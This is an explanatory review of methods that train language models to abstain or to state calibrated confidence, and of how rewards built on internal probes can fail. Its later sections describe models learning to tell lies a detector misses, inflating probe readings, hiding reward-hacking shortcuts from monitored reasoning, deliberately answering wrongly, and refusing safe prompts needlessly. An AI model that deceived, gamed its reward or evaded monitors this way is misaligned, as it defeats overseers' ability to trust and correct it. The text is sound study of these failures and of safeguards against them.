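Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and the average activation is (4, 1) for known questions and (0, 1) for unknown ones, so *v* is (4, 0). With α = 0.5, a known question at (3, 2) gets the target (5, 2), and an unknown one at (1, 0) gets (−1, 0). The gap along *v* grows from 2 to 6, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both questions the same way. Users' later questions aren't labeled as known or unknown, so the trained model has to compute the right shift from the activations alone.

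CASAL is a borderline case among methods that train what a model says or does, because its training objective is defined on activations. But it uses graded answers to choose which way to move the activations for each question, so training does not reward the model for making an unknown question look known.

Yang and colleagues report about 30% to 40% less hallucination, measured as the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer. The table shows two tests on questions from a different part of the dataset used for training.

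| Test | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trained on Wikipedia questions, tested on web questions | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA, trained on one group, tested on another | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |

In a separate comparison, accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1% on PopQA but hardly changed on TriviaQA or EntityQA, a set of questions about named people and things. The model declined slightly fewer known questions on those two datasets. Scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and science stayed about the same.

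Accuracy and abstentions on known PopQA questions add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figure apparently covers only questions the model attempted. If so, the share of known questions it answered correctly in the second test fell from about 75% to 68%. A higher answering threshold would not by itself lower accuracy on attempted questions, so the training seems to have damaged some recall too.

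Yang and colleagues also trained a model on TriviaQA and tested it on EntityQA, where they report that hallucination fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the hallucination rate and accuracy reported for EntityQA before training are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions, which looks like a copying error. None of the tests appears to cover questions that the model gets right about half the time, where deciding whether to answer is hardest.

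### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without editing the activations directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule from the first section with *L* = 1, so the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

The training used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.25, so the abstention, which earns 0, becomes more likely. With two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore favours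 abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones. If abstentions and wrong answers both earned −1, an abstention could never score above the average.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG question-answering benchmark, with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with a right-or-wrong reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but also twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). Without documents, the gain came almost entirely from abstention. Averaged over four datasets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. A Qwen model lost about four points of accuracy.

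Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If abstaining earns *b*, answering is better when 2*p* − 1 > *b*, or *p* > (1 + *b*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 75% to 50% added answers to 9.7% of the questions, and about 63% of the added answers were right, as the rule predicts. Lowering it to 25% added another 8.6%, but only about 13% of those were right, so the model was poor at picking out questions on which it had a modest chance of being right. These figures are approximate because they are net changes between separate training runs. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026)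 also reports that the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes a version in which the user chooses a risk level *t* and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1, which makes the threshold exactly *t* by the formula above.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer could also lead a model to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining scores above average. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

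Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In a first stage of training, they mix this with a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions from web searches, were:

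| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score, *L* = 1 | Net score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

KARL does better than TruthRL if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, and worse if it loses more. KARL's reward encourages answers with a fairly low chance of being right. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below about 20%. A model trained this way may give an answer without hedging when its internal state supports little more than a guess. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) stays closer to the 50% rule. In its method for AI systems that search the web, the basic reward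 for abstaining is one minus the model's estimated chance of success on that question, with a correction when the model abstains too much.

These rewards depend only on graded outcomes, so a model could earn them by learning which topics to avoid instead of using information about its own chances of success. Results on unfamiliar tasks help distinguish these possibilities. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained Llama on school maths. It answered 84.6% of problems correctly, up from 83.0% before training, and gave fewer wrong answers. Another model, trained by supervised fine-tuning to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong, abstained on 91% of the same maths problems, most of which it could solve before that training.

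### Rewards for calibrated confidence

An abstention reward teaches a yes-or-no decision at one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a number for how sure it was. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let *q* be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

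If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model earns 1 − (*q* − 1)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

E[*R*] = *p*(1 − (*q* − 1)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term penalizes misstating the chance of being right, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so training still favors accurate answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the stated confidence is 60%, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 if the stated confidence is 30%. Stating 90% for the weaker answer lowers its expected reward to −0.27.

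The reward is also higher for honest confidence than for confidence that is merely calibrated. In the example of 100 questions, a model that outputs "60%" every time gets an average reward of 0.36 per question. If it outputs "90%" when its signal is high and "30%" when its signal is low, the average is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45.

Other formulas can reward deliberately wrong answers. Without the first *c*, a model could get the best possible score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding *c* to a logarithmic penalty doesn't always prevent this. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen on practical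 datasets.

Calibration rewards and abstention rewards are closely related. Suppose a separate program passes on the answer only when *q* is at least *t*, and scores *c* − *t* when it does. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and doubling it, gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward:

2∫₀^*q* (*c* − *t*) d*t* = 2*cq* − *q*² = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

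The final step holds because *c*² = *c* when *c* is 0 or 1. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for every penalty at once, and a user can choose the threshold afterwards.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They also tested the model on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

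| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point, and the model's stated confidence began to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, training with the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. The calibration reward roughly halved the calibration error there, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large.

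Discrimination does not always improve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on maths. The model had rarely stated low confidence before training, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces. Its stated confidence stayed clustered around a few values. It improved its average calibration by shifting between those values, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

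The reward can also make the model less honest. For the birthdays from the unreliable website, it would train the model to say "50%" while its activations might still indicate 95%. The 50% would be more useful to a reader, but it would not match the model's own state unless that state changed too.

### Tracking accuracy near home and consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from this kind of training. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering, how much probability they would give the right option in a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training. Each trained copy could only make predictions, so it was forecasting the original model's accuracy.

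Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73. But on many questions, the predictions followed *output consistency* more closely than accuracy. For a question with *M* options, consistency is

1 − *H*/log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option, whether or not that option is right.

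Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction based on consistency therefore makes the model appear equally reliable on a fact it knows and on a mistake it almost always makes. Asking again does not help, because the model will probably repeat the mistake. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a fact, its internal state may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

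On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplication as well as single-digit addition and subtraction, so this test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test was. When Yax and colleagues gave the models trained on arithmetic the science and medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy.

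Across individual questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training data. They began to track consistency early in training, but tracked accuracy only later and only near the training data. Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to an outside observer learning from experience which topics a model is good at. Such an observer can learn that a model makes confident mistakes about one subject, but this helps little in predicting its mistakes about another.

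In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions, then sampled three more answers to each. All three matched the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, with AUROCs of about 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. Stated confidence may therefore draw on more than consistency, though 17 errors are too few to establish this.

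### The case for training, premise by premise

The argument that training of this kind can make models more honest has five premises:

1. Models contain a signal that predicts whether they will succeed.
2. The signal concerns the model's own ability.
3. Training can tie answers to the signal.
4. The tie holds on new topics.
5. The tie survives further training.

There is good evidence that models have an internal signal of whether they will succeed, and it can be much better calibrated than the confidence they state. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions and applied it to Qwen3-14B's activations after the model had reasoned but before it answered. On a different set of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. The signal may still miss a lot.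 The probe was poor at choosing between several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65, and consistent errors may leave no trace at all. These gaps make a model's report less useful, but the report can still be honest, because honesty requires a model to report what its state contains.

It is less certain that the signal concerns the model's own ability, because it may mostly reflect how hard or familiar a question is. Ashuach and colleagues found only a small advantage for a model's own activations. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It compared versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining, using questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong. Since both versions answered the same question, a measure of its difficulty has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

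For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, confidence based on the consistency of its answers scored 0.73 on these questions, and a confidence estimator trained on earlier versions scored 0.75, so the signal follows changes in knowledge to some extent. However, reusing an earlier version's confidence scores for later versions gave an AUROC above 0.83 on the full set of questions. Most of what looks like self-knowledge on an ordinary test could therefore come from some questions being easy for every version. These estimators also assessed answers already given, so the test does not settle whether the same holds for signals measured before the model answers.

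Xi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to tie answers to a signal. They took reasoning written by Qwen3-14B, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on the result. In one case, the model had wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and said it was 85% sure. The probe gave 66%, so they changed the stated confidence to 66% and kept the wrong answer. After fine-tuning, calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.113, versus 0.542 for the original model. Fine-tuning without the new numbers improved calibration little.

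The new model, which was not the one the probe had read, may have learned which kinds of question call for which numbers without using its own internal state. Xi and colleagues partly answer this objection by also training a model on the actual share of correct answers to each question. That share estimates accuracy better than the probe does, but the model trained on it was less well calibrated. They suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations encode but has to memorise anything else. A more direct test would alter the signal inside the trained model and check whether the stated number changes accordingly, as Kumaran and colleagues did at the line break after an answer. The same test could also be applied to Yang and Jia's fine-tuning for retraction.

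New topics are a serious problem for these methods. Damani and colleagues' calibration error rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on others. Wang and colleagues found that estimators trained directly on the later versions of a model lost most of their advantage on biomedical questions. The study of ten models found that consistency carries over best, which may explain these results. The methods could be defended on the grounds that consistency is part of the model's own state, so a model that reports it on a new topic may be honest in the sense defined here, even if it repeats a misconception with high confidence. Honesty may therefore transfer better than calibration, but users need both for protection from false answers.

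Later training can easily break the link between a model's expectation of success and its answers. Supervised fine-tuning often makes models invent answers to questions that used to get an "I don't know". *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that the internal distinction between known and unknown questions remains readable after such fine-tuning, and that only about 60 training updates restore much of the lost honesty. Fine-tuning therefore seems to damage the expression of this distinction more than the distinction itself.

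Training can also change the signal itself. Jiang and colleagues found that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning raised readings on the value axis for the words or answers they trained. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an estimator trained when Olmo 3 7B was 10% of the way through pretraining still worked on the finished model, with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for one trained on that model. But they could also train an estimator that lost no accuracy on one version of the model and failed on the next. A model that is well calibrated now may not be after the next round of training, so developers would have to check both the signal and the answers again each time.

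## Rewarding the signal itself, and how a model could learn to game it

Most of the training methods in the previous section reward outcomes, so someone has to mark the answers. A developer without marked answers could instead compute the reward from the model's internal signal, for example by giving a response 0.8 points when a probe estimates an 80% chance that it is right. This reward takes little work to produce and covers questions that nobody has graded. But the model is then trained to raise the probe's reading, which can happen without any improvement in accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

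In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose the signal reads 0.9 on the 50 questions where the model is usually right and 0.3 on the other 50. The average reading is 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy of 60%. Now suppose training raises every reading to 0.9. The average reward has grown by half, but accuracy is still 60%. If the model answers only when the reading is above 0.75, then before this training it gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones. After the training it answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With *L* = 3, its score falls from 30 to −60.

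Raising the readings to 0.98 and 0.82 would also bring the average to 0.9, but it would do less damage than making every reading the same, because no cutoff can separate identical readings. The questions would keep their order, so the developer could restore the old behaviour by moving the cutoff to 0.9.

### What training on a signal can change

In reinforcement learning, a probe can replace the grader, with its reading used only as a score. Training can instead pass gradients through the probe, by calculating how each of the model's weights affects the reading and adjusting the weights to raise it. This can move the activations along the probe's direction even if the model's text hardly changes.

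The developer also chooses whether the probe reads the activations of the model in training or those of a frozen copy of the original model that is given the same response. With a frozen copy, the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text.

An in-advance correctness signal is a poor fit for reinforcement learning because every response to a question starts from the same activation at the question's last token. All the responses would get the same score, so the reward would not favour any of them. If the signal were read from a frozen copy of the model, the score for a given question would also stay the same throughout training. To reward the signal directly, a developer would have to pass gradients through the probe, which is also the easiest way to inflate the signal. The experiments below use signals from during or after the response, so they give only indirect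 evidence about in-advance signals. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that rewards a model for high readings on the value axis or the functional welfare axis.

### Four ways the reward could fail

| Failure | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated signal | Readings rise but accuracy does not | Comparing readings with marked answers, before and after training |
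| Detached reading | The probe no longer reads the information that drives the model's answers | Fitting a new probe, and steering along the old and new directions |
| Needless abstention | The model declines questions it could answer | Requiring answers to questions it used to get right |
| Narrow honesty | Answers match the internal state only on the kinds of question that developers checked | Testing topics and formats that played no part in training or earlier checks |

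A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how a probe can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones even though the model still has that information. Suppose the probe reads the first number, which is 3 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Further training then changes the activations to (3, 2) for right answers and (3, −2) for wrong ones. The old probe now gives 3 for every answer, but a new probe on the second number would separate the two groups perfectly.

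A model may abstain needlessly because wrong answers are penalized or because answering takes effort. Take a question the model would get right 90% of the time after long reasoning. If a wrong answer loses *L* = 3 points, answering earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. If the developer also deducts 0.7 points for the length of the reasoning, answering earns −0.1 and abstaining earns 0. An auditor could detect this by removing the length deduction, requiring an answer and comparing accuracy with the original model's.

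A model that is honest on only a narrow range of questions is hard to notice because it does well on the usual tests. Even the calibrated-confidence rewards in the previous section, which used marked answers, worked much better on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones.

### Using probe scores to reduce hallucination

The most encouraging result comes from the interpretability company Goodfire, where Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own false claims. Their method works as follows:

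1. Gemma writes long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe locates the factual claims, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. For each suspect claim, Gemma decides in a separate text whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
3. Two more probes, reading a frozen copy of the original Gemma, estimate whether the retraction or correction deals with the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

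The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Once trained, the probes scored responses at about a ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from dealing with individual claims, and 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained Gemma produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and its own corrections left in the text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using probes while the model writes, which doesn't require rewarding the signal.

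Two of the four failures seem to have been absent or small. The model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so it had not improved by saying less. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which is evidence against a detached reading. Narrow honesty is harder to exclude because the test questions resembled the training questions. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so neither would have caught an error that Gemini consistently missed, although the researchers checked some of the labels by hand.

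These probes judge claims and corrections that the model has already written, so the experiment does not show that rewarding a forecast of success would work. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might start to evade the probes if training continued.

### When the probe stops working

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses probes for harmful answers to compare two training methods, one that uses the probe's score only as a reward and one that passes gradients through the probe. When training included no penalty for harm, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on the trained model. When the probe served only as a reward, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.86. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, although a new linear probe still reached 0.84 to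 0.86.

Here, a probe's reading became detached from what it was meant to measure. After 400 updates to a Mistral model, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Probes on other layers had also deteriorated, from about the sixth layer onwards, so switching to another of those layers would not have solved the problem. New probes again recovered the information, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

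Reading a frozen copy kept the original probe accurate, but the models trained this way refused 14% to 20% of safe prompts on a test of over-refusal, compared with 2% to 10% for models trained with gradients through the probe.

A fixed probe's weights stay the same while the model it reads keeps changing, so it is a different safeguard from a frozen copy of the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training against such a probe can drive the measured error to zero while the model still complies with harmful requests. Updating the probes throughout training made the model safer and more honest, and probes fitted from scratch afterwards could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty.

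The comparison of gradients and rewards found that the original probe still failed when the probe was refitted during training. The two results are compatible, because in both cases a newly fitted probe worked. A developer therefore needs to fit a new probe after this kind of training, which takes fresh examples with reliable labels. This weakens the method's main advantage, which was that it didn't need such examples.

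The training algorithm also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested models with about 1 billion parameters and found that probes remained useful after preference optimisation but not after supervised fine-tuning. Combining several probes helped only a little. The result may not carry over to overconfidence, which is harder to recognise in the text itself than toxic language is.

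### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave models a stronger incentive to deceive by rewarding them more for a lie than for the truth when a detector missed the lie. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

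The detector was a linear probe on the activations of the original model, mostly Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers turned these values into simulated preferences, choosing an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. (For detected lies the paper gives 5%, but its formula gives 12%.) They then trained models on the preferences, using either DPO or GRPO with a reward model. The results for three of the trained models were:

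| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | About 80% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of deception rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. Lying at random cannot explain this. If the detector catches a share *d* of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* points on average, which is more than the 1 point for honesty only when *d* is below one third. At *d* = 0.57, it earns 0.29. The models must have learned to tell lies that the detector tended to miss, and Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the trained models almost always got past it.

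DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the model gets no feedback on which of its own lies succeed, as it would under GRPO. More accurate reward models generally led to more deception because they reproduced the incentive to deceive more accurately.

The detector read the original model's activations throughout, as the reward probes did in the Goodfire experiment, yet the outcomes were very different. Incentives may explain the difference, since nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured false claims, whereas Cundy and Gleave gave the highest reward to undetected lies. Ordinary training can contain a weaker version of the same incentive if annotators prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and rewarding that preference would then work against a probe for expected success.

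In this experiment, lying means contradicting facts in the prompt, which is easier to define than answering with more confidence than an internal state supports. The dataset also doesn't measure how useful an answer is. The detection rate at which deception became prevalent may therefore be quite different for overconfidence.

### Rewarding a model for being certain

Some developers reward certainty without a probe, using the model's output probabilities or the agreement between its answers. In the most common version, the model answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the majority earns 1 point. If five of eight answers are 12, those five each earn 1 point whether or not 12 is right.

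He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under certain conditions, this training pushes the probability of the initial majority answer towards 1. They trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it improved as much as a model rewarded for correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, an example of an inflated signal. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

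The choice of formula affected what went wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, because three tokens at 0.8 give a product of 0.51 while ten at 0.9 give only 0.35. The trained model wrote very short answers. Averaging uncertainty over the tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Of 25 problems examined individually, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right in only three. In the other 22, it strengthened the answer the model already preferred. This would be especially harmful when that answer is one of the consistent errors described in the previous section, which a model repeats with high confidence.

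Rewarding certainty can still help when the training set is small. Models trained on up to 128 problems did not collapse within 600 steps, whereas those trained on 512 or more consistently did. One model even improved on other maths tests after training on 32 problems for which its majority answer was mostly wrong. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, and that greater certainty helps on new problems where the model's preferred answer is already right.

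*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) suggests why the number of problems matters. Problems share the model's weights, so a tendency that affects every answer, such as a preference for one number, is reinforced by rewards from all of them, while weights specific to one problem are reinforced only by that problem's rewards. With more problems, the model settles more slowly on a separate answer to each, which gives the shared tendency longer to grow. Eventually the model may give the same answer to everything.

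In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and the model samples three at a time. If the preferred answer has probability *p*, the average push towards it is proportional to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

This push is greatest at *p* ≈ 0.79, where *F* is about 0.096. Below that point, the number of problems training can handle before it collapses is roughly proportional to 1/ln(0.096/*F*). *F* is 0.048 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.084 at *p* = 0.7, so the more confident model can handle about five times as many problems. Above *p* ≈ 0.79, the simplified model never collapses. Removing the shared tendency from a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also prevented collapse, and restoring it made training collapse again. But Ding's theory was poor at predicting which training runs would fail, so its thresholds are not a safe guide for real systems.

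A model's confidence may rise during training even without a reward for certainty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong grades also produces overconfidence. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model's uncertainty at important tokens during such training and found that by the end the model was more confident on wrong answers than on right ones. An experiment that rewards the signal therefore needs a comparison with ordinary outcome rewards to tell whether the certainty reward caused any rise in confidence.

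Penalizing confident mistakes can create the opposite problem. *ConfClip* (2025) considers a reward that equals the model's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Suppose three attempts at a hard problem are all wrong, with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their rewards are −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1, which average −0.5. GRPO makes answers that score above the average more likely, so it reinforces the least confident wrong answer. The model may learn to give wrong answers with low confidence instead of solving the problem. *ConfClip* tries to prevent this by limiting the size of the rewards.

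### Pressure on written reasoning

Developers also monitor a model's written reasoning, and Google has published a case in which training changed it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates how training pressure on written reasoning affects *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. The estimate comes from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

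Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model mostly changed how it wrote about shortcuts, so a developer who watched only the vocabulary would have seen a large apparent improvement.

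In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in the other run.

Written reasoning is only an analogy for activations. A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it, but the answer is computed from the activations, so changing them enough to hide information might also damage the answer. Hidden information is also easier to recover from activations. In the experiments on harmful answers, new probes restored almost all the lost accuracy, whereas rereading the reasoning can't recover a remark the model never wrote. Even so, both cases show that a monitor can flag a behaviour less often while the behaviour continues.

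### Can a model change its internal state when told to?

A model that could control its activations might not need training to mislead a probe. A 2026 forum study tested 14 open models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The researchers told each model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The activations pointed further along the direction for that word when the model was told to think about it. The effect appeared in every model and did not clearly depend on size, so the researchers suspected that it came from a simple mechanism that marks some words as important rather than from self-awareness.

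This control did not let models evade a deception probe. The researchers told two Qwen models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, to answer one set of questions wrongly and hide this. The larger model's accuracy on those questions fell from 74% to 22%. Adding an instruction to lower the probe's score did not change the score beyond noise at any layer tested, and both models kept giving deliberately wrong answers.

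The result is reassuring about today's open models when they follow a one-off instruction. It is much weaker evidence about training, which can try thousands of small changes and keep those that raise the reward. The models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment evaded the detector without being instructed to.

### How much the safeguards help

When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can still manipulate the text that the copy processes, and Cundy and Gleave's results show that this can be enough to game the probe. A *held-out* probe, which plays no part in the reward, gives a better check. It is most useful if developers fit it on different examples from the reward probe, because two probes trained on the same data may miss the same things. Developers also need to refit it when the model's activations have shifted.

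Developers can limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. In GRPO they usually do this by replacing the reward *R* with

*R* − β*D*,

where *D* measures how much the trained model's probabilities for its responses differ from the original's (the *KL divergence*), and β sets the strength of the limit. Suppose evasive lies require a *D* of 15 while truthful answers require none. A lie that earns 2 points then scores 0.5 at β = 0.1, less than the 1 point for the truth, but 1.25 at β = 0.05. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a detector that caught about 70% of lies produced roughly 90% undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and almost none when it was high enough.

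This safeguard works only if the original model is fairly honest, because staying close to a model that bluffs preserves the bluffing. A strong limit also restricts useful learning, and Cundy and Gleave doubt it is practical for the largest models, whose developers now tend to use low values of β.

Audits with known answers are the most direct protection against an inflated signal, and they can be small. If readings of 0.9 are accurate, a model should get about 27 of 30 audit questions with that reading right. A model that is right only 60% of the time would get about 18, and the chance of a score that low would be below one in 10,000 if the readings were accurate. Bluffing on a single subject takes far more questions to detect. If that subject makes up 2% of all questions, a random audit of 100 questions has a 13% chance of missing it altogether. Auditors therefore need to sample each subject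 deliberately, and to include questions the original model answered well so that they can detect needless abstention.

The most cautious option is to use the signal only for monitoring, never in the reward. In the Goodfire experiment, this kept about half of the benefit. Some pressure on the signal remains, because a developer who repeats training until the monitor raises no alarm is selecting for models that pass it, whether or not they are honest. Readings can also drift during training that doesn't use them. For example, training a model to prefer arbitrary words raised its reading on the value axis and made its code terser. A signal kept for monitoring therefore still needs regular audits.
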